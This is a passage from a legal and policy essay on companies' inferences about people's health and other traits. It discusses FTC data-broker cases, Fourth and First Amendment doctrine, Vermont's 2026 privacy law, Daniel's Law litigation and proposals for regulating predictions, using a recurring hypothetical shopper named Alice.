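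The commission charged both companies with selling data that revealed visits to sensitive places, and with failing to check that people had consented. It also brought a count against Gravy for selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion. It went further in a count against Mobilewalla, charging that categorising people by sensitive traits for marketing was itself unfair.

Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported the count against Gravy because selling the labels exposed people's religious, political and medical activities, but she opposed the count against Mobilewalla. In her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she argues that sorting people is not intrinsically unfair and that the commission has to weigh injury against benefit for each practice. One benefit she cites is showing a pregnant woman advertisements from centres that offer care before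 and after the birth. Like Skopek, who distinguishes losing privacy from having it violated, she places the wrong outside the inference itself, in her case in the sale.

### The private investigator

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, voted for both settlements but rejected both counts about sensitive traits. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he compares the brokers to a private investigator who follows someone along public streets to a church, a party meeting or a hospital. The investigator may conclude that the person practises that religion, belongs to that party or is ill, and sell the conclusion to a client, but he may not trespass, hide a camera in the church or extort information from hospital staff. Ferguson writes that "merely drawing a conclusion from lawfully obtained data does not violate Section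 5", although using a conclusion about race to refuse someone a job may violate civil rights law.

He also objects to the commission's list of sensitive traits. The list includes attending a protest, which people do in order to be seen, and omits owning a gun, which many Americans would hate for a broker to know about. He thinks any such list will be arbitrary or political, and proposes treating conclusions "as no different than the underlying data", so that a company would need adequate consent for both.

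The comparison between brokers and private investigators is weak because brokers work at a much larger scale. An investigator follows one person at a time, and only if a client will pay for it. Gravy's figures amount to about 17 signals a day from each of a billion devices, so it could label everyone who attended a certain church without anyone singling them out. Brokers can also trace people's past movements, which an investigator hired today cannot observe. According to the complaint against Mobilewalla, one client drew virtual boundaries around the homes of people connected with a private lawsuit and traced their movements over the previous two years, including any visits to federal law enforcement offices.

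Ferguson partly accepts this. An investigator can follow people in the street without their consent, yet Ferguson agrees that selling precise location data without consent is unfair, so his position is more protective than his analogy. But that protection depends on consent, and Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, pointed out that most people have no idea that Mobilewalla holds data about them. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* makes the related point that people have to opt out one company at a time, although the harm comes from the whole system of brokers.

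Alice's case depends on other people's data, unlike the two brokers' cases, since a person's religion can be guessed from weekly church attendance without a training set. Under Ferguson's rule, the retailer may draw any inference from data it lawfully obtained. Alice handed over her purchase data and the volunteers agreed to the study, so the rule allows the retailer's inference about her. The rule is nearly Mainz's Inference Principle applied to companies.

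The investigator also relies on what he knows about other people, for instance that patients go to hospitals. But everybody knows that, so a woman who walks into a cancer clinic can guess what an onlooker will think. Alice can't guess what her shopping reveals, because the link between the products and the condition is in a table she has never seen. So the analogy shows that observing people in public is lawful, but not that they have accepted every conclusion a stranger could draw with private statistics.

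Ferguson's alternative would help Alice if her consent had to cover the conclusion drawn about her. Parts of his statement support that reading. He says that companies violate Section 5 when they sell categories made from data collected without consent "for such use", and that fairness might require more than vague, hidden disclosures. The retailer would then have to tell Alice, before collecting her data, that it meant to estimate her health, which is close to the rule in Washington. But he also writes that the act does not limit how someone analyses lawfully acquired data. If Alice's consent to the collection of her receipts covers any later analysis, his alternative gives her no new protection.

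### What the orders changed

The commission made both orders final in January 2025, days before Ferguson became chairman. The orders ban the companies from using or selling data on visits to listed places, including medical facilities, religious organisations and union offices, with exceptions such as national security in Gravy's case. They restrict the data used to make inferences more than the inferences themselves. Maternity clothes shops are on neither list, so a broker with proper consent could still use visits there to infer a pregnancy.

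The orders also require the companies to delete their old location data and anything they developed from it, unless they have proof of consent or make the data anonymous. This remedy could protect outsiders, because the companies would have to delete models as well as records. But it applies to data that a company should not have had, so it would not cover the volunteers' table, which came from people who agreed.

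Both companies settled, so no court decided in these cases whether sorting people by sensitive traits is unfair. In January 2026, the commission, chaired by Ferguson, finalized an order against General Motors for selling drivers' location and driving data without their informed consent. That charge fits his approach because it concerns consent to the sale, not the conclusions insurers could draw from the data.

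### When the government infers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable government searches. The Supreme Court has twice rejected officials' argument that the ban did not apply because they had only made an inference.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents in a car pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house and found that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. They correctly concluded that he was growing marijuana under lamps. The majority held that the scan was a search and rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". The four dissenting justices thought the agents had only measured heat outside the house and reasoned about what was inside.

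In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 129 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. Each record placed him only within a wedge of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The government argued that such rough data did not amount to tracking him. The Court answered that prosecutors had combined the records with other information to place him at a series of robberies, and had relied on them in their closing argument. It held that getting even seven days of such records is a search, which generally requires a warrant. Collecting data can therefore be a search even when the conclusions drawn from it are uncertain, which matters for estimates like Alice's 46%.

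These rulings don't bind private companies, and agencies have avoided them by buying data from such companies. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold location data to government customers, reportedly including the FBI and the tax authorities. In a statement printed in the Federal Register, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya objected that the data could locate a phone to within a metre and that agencies were buying, without a warrant, data that required one under *Carpenter*. Holyoak shared his concern. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to end such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

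Ferguson also cites *Kyllo*, but as support for dropping the list of sensitive traits. In that case, the Court refused to protect only "intimate details" of life at home because nobody could say in advance which details were intimate. It instead protected every detail inside the home, so the case supports Ferguson's demand for consent to all conclusions better than his view that companies may draw any conclusions they like.

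Both cases concerned facts the government had gathered about the suspect himself, not patterns learned from other people. *Kyllo* also covers only technology that is not in general public use. If a detective asked a language model to infer from Alice's posts whether she was ill, he would be using public text and a commercially available tool.

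## Does the First Amendment protect making predictions about people?

Companies that trade in information argue that the Constitution forbids some state privacy rules about inferences. This argument goes further than Ferguson's dissent, which interpreted a statute that Congress could change. If the retailer has a constitutional right to work out Alice's 46%, neither Congress nor a state can take that right away without a very strong reason.

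The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds the federal government and the states, even when they only let one private person sue another over something he said. Judges test a challenged law in one of three ways:

- **Rational basis review** is for ordinary business rules, such as limits on opening hours. The law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, and it nearly always survives.
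- **Intermediate scrutiny** is for most limits on advertising, and for laws that restrict speech only as a side effect. The government must show that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to.
- **Strict scrutiny** is for most laws that restrict speech because of its topic or viewpoint. The government needs a compelling interest that no less restrictive law could serve, and it usually loses.

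Lawyers call both of the stricter tests heightened scrutiny. Judges are unlikely to strike down a privacy law they see as an ordinary business rule, so much of the argument is about whether making a prediction counts as speech.

### A right to stop people speaking about you

The law professor Eugene Volokh set out the best-known version of the objection in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000). He argues that a right to control information about yourself is a right to have the government stop other people from speaking about you. A shop that tells an insurer what Alice bought is communicating a fact, and the First Amendment generally bars the government from preventing that.

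Volokh makes an exception for promises. In 1991 the Supreme Court let a man sue two newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it. Volokh thinks that doctors and lawyers make such promises implicitly, but he doubts that most people expect a grocer to keep their purchases secret. He tentatively accepts that a legislature could write a promise of confidentiality into certain kinds of purchase, provided that sellers could openly refuse to make it. That would give Alice some protection against her grocer, but none against a data broker she has never dealt with.

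Volokh's main worry is about precedent. If judges allow privacy laws because they protect people's dignity, a university could defend a code against offensive speech on the same grounds. If judges allow them because nobody needs to know what someone buys, a state could use that reasoning to ban sexual material. Volokh says he wouldn't be terribly upset by an exception for privacy alone, so his conclusion depends heavily on how well judges could keep it narrow.

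The article also covers only rules about communication. Volokh sets aside rules about gathering information and the rule that credit bureaus must notify people about certain reports. A retailer that calculates Alice's 46% without telling anyone isn't communicating, so his argument would need a further step to apply to it.

A post on the Technology Liberation Front blog applies the First Amendment argument to inferences, in response to Paul Ohm's suggestion that the law might one day regulate them. It uses the example of a local butcher to show that inferences have always been part of commerce, and argues that a clear rule about which ones to forbid would be hard to write. That is a real problem for lawmakers, but it doesn't make the butcher's private guess a form of speech.

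### Doctors' prescriptions

The Supreme Court came closer to addressing inferences in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). American pharmacies record which doctor prescribed each drug, and many sold these records to data-mining companies. The companies produced reports on each doctor's prescribing and leased them to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2011), some doctors found the better-targeted visits useful, while others thought the practice invaded their privacy.

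In 2007 Vermont barred pharmacies and insurers from selling these records, or letting anyone use them to market drugs, unless the doctor consented. It also barred manufacturers from using them for marketing, but made exceptions for other purposes, including health research. Three data miners and an association of manufacturers sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the law six to three.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, objected that the law disfavoured marketing as a kind of speech and manufacturers as a group of speakers. Vermont could apparently have supplied the same records to academics who wanted to persuade doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs. The legislature had also stated that the goals of marketing programmes were "often in conflict with the goals of the state". Kennedy concluded that Vermont was putting one side of an argument at a disadvantage because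 it disliked what that side said.

Kennedy also wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Companies often quote this sentence because a prediction is newly created information, but the decision didn't depend on it. Kennedy saw a strong argument that the prescription records were themselves speech, but he didn't settle the point. According to the official summary of *Sorrell*, the law needed heightened scrutiny even if the records were a mere commodity. He didn't choose between intermediate and strict scrutiny because he thought the law would fail both. He added that a law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, like the federal health privacy law, would have been a very different case.

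The precedents behind the sentence are also about telling people things. One involved a radio station that broadcast a phone call someone else had illegally recorded. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) picks out two others, about beer labels and a credit report. None involved a law against working something out. The detailers did make a kind of prediction when they used past prescriptions to guess which doctors would be interested in a drug. But Vermont had restricted using the records to choose whom to talk to and what to say, and the majority treated that as a restriction on talking.

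### A right to create knowledge

In 2014 the legal scholar Jane Bambauer made an argument missing from Volokh's article, that freedom of speech includes a right to create knowledge. She argues that a law therefore needs heightened scrutiny whenever its purpose is to interfere with learning something. When it is unclear whether the First Amendment covers an activity, she thinks judges should ask why the government wants to regulate it. In her view, lawmakers worry about data because it can inform people and give them new opinions. By this reasoning, a ban on calculating Alice's 46% would need heightened scrutiny, because it aims to keep the retailer from finding something out.

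Some rulings support part of this. In 2012, for example, a federal appeals court stopped Illinois from prosecuting people for recording police officers working in public. The judges reasoned that a right to publish recordings would mean little if the state could ban making them. The retailer's case is different because it does not plan to publish anything about Alice, so banning the calculation would keep nothing from the public.

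Bambauer's motive test is also hard to apply when lawmakers want to keep someone ignorant in order to prevent something else. With the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, for example, Congress wanted employers not to know about workers' genes, but only because an employer who knows might refuse to hire someone. If the test looks at the immediate purpose, the act interferes with knowledge and needs heightened scrutiny, but if it looks at the final purpose, the act is a rule about hiring. The same problem arises with a law that stops an insurer from estimating Alice's health so that it can't charge her more.

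Even under her approach, a law can survive heightened scrutiny. The government would have to give good reasons and evidence for stopping the retailer, which it wouldn't have to do for an ordinary business rule.

### The argument in state legislatures

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose nearly 400 members include publishers and data companies, has used the First Amendment objection in lobbying. In 2022 it commissioned a legal memo from Seth Waxman, a former U.S. solicitor general, and it published the memo in April 2025. According to an SIIA newsletter (2025), Waxman concluded that inferences drawn from public information are speech, and that laws restricting their publication are probably unconstitutional.

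The association had already made this argument in opposing a Maine privacy bill, which did not pass. The bill exempted publicly available information, but not inferences that revealed sensitive facts about someone, even if a company drew them only from public sources. In its letter, SIIA (2024) called the public domain "a one-way ratchet" that also protects the inferences and opinions people form from it.

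In May 2026 the association opposed a similar clause in S.71, a privacy bill that Vermont's Senate had passed. The bill exempted publicly available information, so any data the Senate excluded from that category fell under the bill's rules, including people's right to have data deleted. In a letter to a House committee, SIIA (2026) objected to five of these exclusions. It argued that companies combine public records to check identities and detect fraud, and that criminals could demand the deletion of the warning signs. It thought the clause on sensitive inferences was especially hard to defend because it depended on the content of an inference about a person.

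The table compares the five exclusions with the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026), which the governor signed on June 16, 2026.

| Excluded from "publicly available information" in the Senate's bill | The law as signed |
|---|---|
| Profiles of people offered on public websites | Kept |
| Information made available for sale | Kept, but only for the rights to see, correct and transfer data |
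| Inferences from the kinds of information listed before | Kept only for inferences from website profiles |
| Sensitive inferences drawn only from several public sources | Dropped |
| Personal data made by combining personal and public information | Kept |

The association's letter may thus have led legislators to remove one clause and narrow two. Its influence is hard to tell because the committee was already redrafting the bill and, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *S.71 (Act 145)* (2026), also heard from bankers, doctors and the attorney general's office. EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote no because they wanted stronger protections. The law takes effect on January 1, 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's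 *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

The clause that Vermont dropped would have mattered to people whose public posts someone feeds into a language model to guess their health or sexual orientation, though not to Alice, whose receipts aren't public. Even without the clause, these people may have some protection. The law's definition of personal data includes "derived data", such as inferences and predictions, and it defines public information as information that somebody has made available. A company's unpublished conclusion isn't available to anyone else, so the attorney general could argue that it is personal data, even though every post behind it was public.

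The association has a strong argument when a company publishes information from public records. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that Georgia couldn't punish a broadcaster for naming a murdered rape victim, because her name was in court documents open to the public. That ruling is harder to extend to a conclusion that appears in no record. The letter also groups journalists who publish their inferences with lenders who use them to reject applicants, although a law could easily treat the two differently.

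### Are privacy rules speech rules?

Neil Richards, another law professor, answered Volokh in 2005 in *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment*. He divides privacy rules into those about collecting information, using it, disclosing it and telemarketing. He argues that only telemarketing rules clearly restrict speech, and that governments may still regulate telemarketing a good deal. The law has never treated using information to make a decision as speech, and collecting information is no more speech than that. Disclosure rules are a harder case, but Richards thinks that a rule about what a shop may do with facts it learned from a customer regulates their business relationship, like a rule about refunds.

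He also points out that the First Amendment gives little protection to many things people do with words, such as asking someone to commit a crime or offering a rival company a deal to fix prices. If every rule about information needed heightened scrutiny, judges would have to review a large part of business law.

Richards compares this with *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Judges used that freedom against other economic laws until the Court abandoned the approach in the 1930s. Richards fears that freedom of speech could now let judges overrule legislatures in the same way. Kennedy answered this kind of worry in *Sorrell* by quoting Justice Holmes's *Lochner* dissent, which said that the Constitution doesn't enact a particular economic theory. Kennedy added that it does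 enact the First Amendment. His answer is a good one if the law restricts speech, but the two sides disagree about whether it does.

Richards wrote six years before *Sorrell*, and the ruling weakens part of his scheme because the Court struck down a rule about using information. His defenders can reply that the use in *Sorrell* was marketing, which is itself speech. Using the same records to decide which doctors a hospital should hire would have been different. Kennedy said that the First Amendment allows laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. His example was a ban on race-based hiring, which may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

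Defenders of privacy laws therefore read *Sorrell* narrowly, as a case about a state that took sides between drug companies and their critics. On this reading, a law that limits health predictions by every company, whatever the company wants to say, is at little risk of being struck down. The opinion's passage on the federal health privacy law and its emphasis on Vermont's hostility to one message support this reading. The sentence about creating information counts against it, as does Kennedy's objection to rules based on content, since a law about health predictions singles out a subject even if it takes no side.

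### Credit reports

Credit reports have long contained judgments about people, so they are a closer comparison to predictions than newspapers are. In 1985 the Supreme Court decided a case in which Dun & Bradstreet had wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor was bankrupt. A teenager the company paid to read court papers had confused the contractor with one of the contractor's former employees. The Court let the contractor collect punitive damages without the proof required in cases about public affairs. According to the leading opinion, this was because the report concerned no public issue and went only to a few paying customers who had agreed not to pass it on.

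*Sorrell* cites this case to show that a credit report is speech. The case does support that, but it also shows that such speech gets less protection. A broker that falsely told insurers Alice had the condition would be in much the same position as Dun & Bradstreet. It would be safer telling them only that she had a 46% chance of having it, because that figure is accurate for people with her basket.

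In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, relied on the 1985 decision to uphold a ban on selling marketing lists made from credit files. The credit bureau Trans Union had sold the names and addresses of people who met criteria such as having a car loan. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny and found that protecting the privacy of credit information justified the ban. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, though Kennedy thought it should. Even after Kennedy wrote the *Sorrell* opinion, a federal judge in Pennsylvania upheld a rule that keeps most arrests more than seven years old out of background reports.

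### Clearview and the California children's law

Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, argued that an Illinois law violated its freedom of speech by requiring companies to get a person's consent before making a faceprint, a numerical description of a face. In 2021 a state judge in Chicago accepted that making faceprints for a search service had some First Amendment protection, but applied intermediate scrutiny and let the case continue. Clearview had taken its photos from public websites, but this didn't change the result, because people who post a photo have not published a faceprint. In 2022 Clearview settled and agreed not to sell its faceprint database to most private companies.

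The ruling helps Alice because it treats information that a computer extracts as distinct from the public material it came from. It also shows that a privacy law can survive even if making information gets some First Amendment protection. But a faceprint identifies someone, whereas the retailer already knows who Alice is and wants to predict something about her.

A dispute over a California law on children's privacy concerned prediction more directly. The law barred online companies from profiling children by default, with some exceptions, and defined profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's health, interests or behaviour. NetChoice, an association of technology companies, challenged the law, and in 2023 a federal judge, Beth Labson Freeman, blocked all of it. She relied on *Sorrell* to treat the law's rules on collecting and using data as restrictions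 on speech, and thought the profiling rule would also stop companies from showing useful material to vulnerable teenagers.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the district judge about one part of the law, which forced companies to express opinions by making them report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material. But it lifted her order against the profiling rule and others like it, because NetChoice had asked for the rules to be struck down in every application and she hadn't considered enough of the situations they would cover. In March 2025 she blocked the whole law again on the broader ground that its coverage depends on the content of a website. The state appealed.

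The Ninth Circuit's approach matters for predictions because companies use them for different purposes. A streaming service predicts which film a child will like in order to recommend it, which looks like speech. A lender predicts whether an adult will repay a loan in order to decide whether to approve it. A single rule against profiling can cover both uses, so it could be constitutional when applied to the lender and unconstitutional when applied to the streaming service.

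### Laws that hide officials' addresses

In 2020 a lawyer with a grudge used people-search websites to find the New Jersey home of a federal judge, Esther Salas, and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. More than a dozen states now restrict the publication of officials' addresses, most through versions of New Jersey's Daniel's Law.

A New Jersey law lets judges and police officers demand that even news sites remove their addresses. In 2025 the state's highest court upheld the law against a journalist who wanted to print the exact address of a city's police director. Volokh and Bambauer discuss this as the leading case on the subject in the podcast *Free Speech and Doxing*.

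West Virginia's version has done worse in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the part that let officials sue anyone who disclosed their home address or unpublished phone number without permission, in circumstances where a reasonable person would expect harassment or harm. Troutman Pepper Locke's *West Virginia's Daniel's Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (2025) explains that he applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted truthful, noncommercial speech based on its content. Officials could sue without first asking the company to remove the address or showing that it knew it was doing anything wrong, and a narrower law could have protected them. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026), added that the law had no exemption for news reporting.

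The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for West Virginia and nearby states, upheld this decision on October 27, 2026. Law360's *4th Circuit Says W.Va. Daniel's Law Is Unconstitutional* reports that the court applied what it called "well-established" First Amendment principles. *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judges thought the law differed from other states' laws, but that the ruling might still influence the New Jersey litigation.

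That litigation is a set of lawsuits against data brokers. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, had asked the state's highest court what a broker must have known or intended to be liable. The state court answered on August 12 that an official who claims only actual damages doesn't have to prove knowledge or intent, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). First Amendment experts told Law360 in *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* that this probably doomed the law. In September the Third Circuit refused to pause the lawsuits while it considered the challenge, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

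These rulings concern disclosing a fact to strangers, so they would apply fairly directly to a website that published a list of people who probably have Alice's condition. They give little guidance about a retailer that keeps its estimate private. The rulings also show that a law's wording can decide a case. A law that applied only after Alice told the company to stop would avoid one of the faults that judges found in West Virginia's law.

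The Supreme Court has been more willing to accept internet regulation. The lawyers Ward and Loftus point to two rulings in 2025 that upheld an age-verification law and a law against foreign-owned platforms under intermediate scrutiny. In the second ruling, on TikTok, the Court accepted that the government had an important interest in keeping China's government from collecting data on 170 million Americans. The U.S. government was also concerned about people who had never joined TikTok, because the app could read the contact lists on users' phones.

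### Has a court ruled on inference itself?

No American appeals court appears to have directly decided whether the First Amendment gives a company the right to infer something private about a person. The closest rulings on predictions concern organisations. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a Colorado school district's lawsuit against the credit rating agency Moody's, which had published a "negative outlook" on the district's debt. The court held that the First Amendment protected this assessment because it was an opinion that nobody could prove false.

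In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to give rating agencies the same First Amendment protection when they had sent their ratings only to a select group of investors. If judges treated predictions about people the same way, a newspaper forecast that an election candidate would die in office would get strong protection, and an estimate of Alice's health that a broker sold to three insurers would get less. It is unclear from these cases how judges would treat an estimate that never leaves the retailer's computer.

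### Four laws that might protect Alice

Suppose a state considers four laws about estimates like Alice's 46%. The first would bar companies from inferring a customer's health from other data without her consent. The second would require them to delete such an estimate when she asks. The third would bar them from selling it, and the fourth from using it to set prices or decide whom to hire or insure.

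A ban on inferring would have to exempt private thoughts. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that Georgia couldn't punish a man for having obscene films at home, partly because the state may not control what people think. A law that punished Holmes for deducing Annabel's illness would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

A ban on companies predicting people's health without their consent is the hardest of the four to judge. The retailer would argue that it is creating information and that the law singles out information about health. The state would reply that running customers' receipts through a scoring program is a business practice rather than speech. The consent requirement would help the state, because in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring phone companies to get customers' consent before giving their calling records to marketing partners.

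Exceptions create a further difficulty, because Mühlhoff's list of permitted uses would favour health research over marketing, and the Court counted the same preference against Vermont's law. However, the federal health privacy law also permits disclosure only for listed purposes, and Kennedy mentioned it with approval. So a state would do best to forbid most uses and allow a few for good reasons, rather than allow most uses and forbid the one it dislikes.

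**A duty to delete** gives the company a warning, because Alice must ask before it can break the law. That warning doesn't always make the duty constitutional. To prevent age discrimination, California required IMDbPro, a subscription website for the film industry, to remove actors' ages on request. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit struck the law down under strict scrutiny. The state had not shown why it couldn't enforce its discrimination laws against the studios instead of suppressing accurate information.

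IMDb was publishing the ages, whereas the retailer keeps its estimate in a customer file. Deleting the estimate would not stop anyone from speaking, although Bambauer would say that it destroys knowledge. The retailer would also have a weaker complaint than IMDb because it could quickly recalculate the 46% if it kept the receipts and the table. For the same reason, the duty to delete would achieve little without a ban on recalculating, which would need its own defence.

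**A limit on selling** restricts the spread of information, so it is the most likely of the four to count as a rule about speech. Maryland already has such a law, and New Jersey's new data broker law also bans sales of sensitive data. Businesses have complained that New Jersey's ban is unclear, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. The Trans Union ruling supports such laws, because a health estimate sold to an insurer is as private a matter as a marketing list made from credit files. A ban only on sales for marketing would invite comparison with Vermont's law. If a ban also covered free publication by newspapers, it would have the same problem as West Virginia's.

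**A limit on decisions** is the safest under the First Amendment. Raising Alice's price is conduct, even if the retailer has to print the new price on a label. In 2017 the Supreme Court illustrated this with a hypothetical law requiring every New York delicatessen to charge $10 for a sandwich. The law would change the menus, but only as a side effect of regulating the price. Laws against discrimination in hiring and lending also regulate conduct, and the IMDb ruling suggests that judges prefer them to laws that hide facts people might use to discriminate.

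This protection would not extend to the leaflet. Choosing whom to send an advertisement is part of speaking, as it was for the detailers in Vermont, so courts would have to apply heightened scrutiny to a ban on using the 46% to pick recipients. The Constitution therefore gives the retailer more freedom to tell Alice about a treatment than to charge her extra because she may need one. A state can probably let her refuse the leaflets. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let people order companies to stop mailing them advertisements they found sexually provocative, and held that nobody has a right to send mail to an unwilling recipient.

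## Should the law restrict the prediction or what is done with it?

American courts would probably accept a law that stopped an insurer from charging Alice more sooner than one that stopped the retailer from estimating her health. But a limit on decisions does nothing for someone whom a company scores and then leaves alone. Scholars and regulators have proposed rules for nearly every stage, from training a model to printing a price. Three cases help to compare them:

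- **The hospital.** A hospital runs a model on a patient's records, finds that she has a high risk of a disease, and warns her.
- **The shop.** A shop predicts from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant and sends her coupons for baby products, as Target did.
- **The insurer.** An insurer charges people more if they live in Alice's postcode. With the same yearly cost of $1,000 for each ill customer as before, it would charge $100 in her postcode and $47 elsewhere instead of $50 everywhere, so 540 healthy people there would pay double.

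Hardly anyone wants to stop the hospital, so a proposal that would stop it is flawed. The other two cases are more debatable, because some women want the coupons and the insurer's prices are accurate on average.

### Justifying a prediction in advance

Data protection law gives people more control over the facts they hand over than over the conclusions companies draw. In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, called inferences "economy class" personal data for this reason. They proposed a new right with two parts. Before a company used a risky kind of inference widely, it would have to explain:

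1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The retailer would struggle with the first two if it only wanted to sell Alice something. Wachter and Mittelstadt warn, for example, that inferring a gambling or alcohol addiction in order to target advertisements may harm people.

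The third duty would make the retailer check whether its shoppers resemble the volunteers. It could examine 200 shoppers who show the pattern. If only 1% of all shoppers have the condition, about 28 of the 200 would have it instead of the expected 92, and chance could not explain such a gap. But the retailer would have to learn the medical status of those 200 people.

The duty would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation. It would also cover predictions and opinions that are hard to verify but lead to important decisions. Companies could still experiment, because the duty would begin only with widespread use.

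After a company makes a prediction about someone, she could object that it was wrong, irrelevant or drawn from intrusive data, and offer more information. If the company wrongly thinks she owns a home, she can show that she rents. If it predicts that she will default on a loan within five years, nobody can yet show who is right, so she can only try to persuade the company. Wachter and Mittelstadt would leave the final judgment to the company to preserve its freedom to assess people.

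Such challenges can expose other people. Suppose 300 of the 475 healthy people with Alice's pattern send the retailer a negative test result. Of the 575 people who stay silent, 400 are ill, so the estimated chance that each silent person is ill rises from 46% to 70%. The right would therefore need to include a ban on drawing conclusions from silence, like the veto that Sun proposed for prices.

The regulators who enforce the GDPR would also enforce the right, since it would be part of data protection law. Wachter and Mittelstadt also want outsiders to help judge whether an inference is worth the intrusion, so that companies don't decide this alone. But the CJEU would have to accept a wider role for data protection law, which it has held is not a way to correct officials' or examiners' assessments. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that regulators should not re-mark exams. But failed candidates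 have other ways to appeal, while people assessed by private companies often have none.

Germany had a narrower version for credit scoring, which applied from 2010 and is no longer in force. Companies had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, could not base a score solely on someone's address, and had to tell the person if the score used their address at all. A similar rule for insurance would do little about the postcode price, because an insurer could comply by adding one more fact, such as age.

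### Keeping a model to its purpose

Wachter and Mittelstadt oppose letting individuals stop companies from building models, because models bring large public and commercial benefits. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, would restrict models through public authorities rather than individuals. The GDPR limits the purposes for which an organisation may reuse personal data, but this limit doesn't cover anonymised data or anonymous models. An insurer could therefore score its customers with a model built from records that patients gave to clinical research.

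Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine medical researchers training a model to detect depression from speech, using recordings of volunteer psychiatric patients. Many patients would agree to this because it could improve diagnosis. Under the proposed rule, nobody could use the model for any other purpose. Such reuse is a realistic risk, since Heise's *AI models*, an interview with the two researchers, mentions a company that offers employers software to recognise depressed applicants by voice.

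The limit would bind every later developer and provider of the model, and a supervisory authority could check compliance without waiting for a complaint. This suits people in Alice's position, who cannot act together and rarely learn that a company has scored them.

The rule depends on how narrowly the purpose is defined. Wachter and Mittelstadt observe that companies have weakened the GDPR's own limit by naming very vague purposes in their terms and conditions. A general language model's purpose, such as answering questions, is even vaguer and doesn't exclude guessing whether a stranger is ill. A company can also train a model for a harmful purpose from the start. If the insurer builds a model from its own claims records specifically to set postcode prices, it hasn't reused anything by setting prices with it.

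A strict purpose limit would block useful reuse of data. Researchers found earthquake survivors in Haiti, for example, by using phone records that a company had collected for other reasons. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have an answer to this problem, because they also want democratic control over where companies may use AI, based on a judgment about which purposes are beneficial. But their proposal would then depend mostly on that judgment.

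Enforcement would also be easier for some models than for others. An authority can keep track of a large model that hospitals license from its developer, but the volunteers' table would be harder to track because it consists of four numbers that anyone could copy from a journal article.

### A hearing for the person predicted

The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving people of life, liberty or property without due process. Due process usually means telling someone the case against her, letting her see and answer the evidence, and letting her appeal. In *Big Data and Due Process*, Crawford and Schultz (2014) propose similar rights against private companies that use big data to make decisions about people. A company would announce what kinds of predictions it makes, and a neutral arbiter could investigate complaints.

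This could help Alice in a way that European law may not. A company covered by the CJEU's ruling on credit assessments has to explain what it did with her data. In a hearing, the evidence against her would include the volunteers' table, so she could ask how the team recruited the volunteers and argue that they don't resemble her.

A fair hearing cannot help much if the evidence is sound. The insurer would show that 10% of people in Alice's postcode have the condition, she would agree that she lives there, and her price would stay the same. Crawford and Schultz's approach also works only when there is a decision to appeal. A woman who receives baby coupons has lost no job, loan or insurance policy, and if she is pregnant, she cannot claim that the shop's prediction was wrong.

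### Harm instead of lists of sensitive data

Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, criticises laws that give extra protection to listed kinds of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. He argues that nobody can tell how dangerous data are by looking only at the data, and that protection should instead be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring them.

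Predictions strengthen his argument, because almost any fact, even an address, can be used to infer something about a person's health. The usual lists of sensitive data leave out addresses, although a killer used one to find Judge Salas's family. They include religion, even for a bishop, whose religion is public.

Under this approach it doesn't matter whether a fact came from Alice, from her cousin or from a model. Solove offers it as a principle for privacy laws in general, so whoever enforces those laws would have to estimate the harm. The hospital's warning would pass easily. The postcode price costs each of 600 customers $50 a year, which a regulator might call trivial, although the total is $30,000. The coupons may please one woman and endanger another whose partner opens her post. A shop can check beforehand whether a trait is on a list, but it cannot easily know how a regulator will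 weigh these harms.

### Does discrimination law already cover the wrong?

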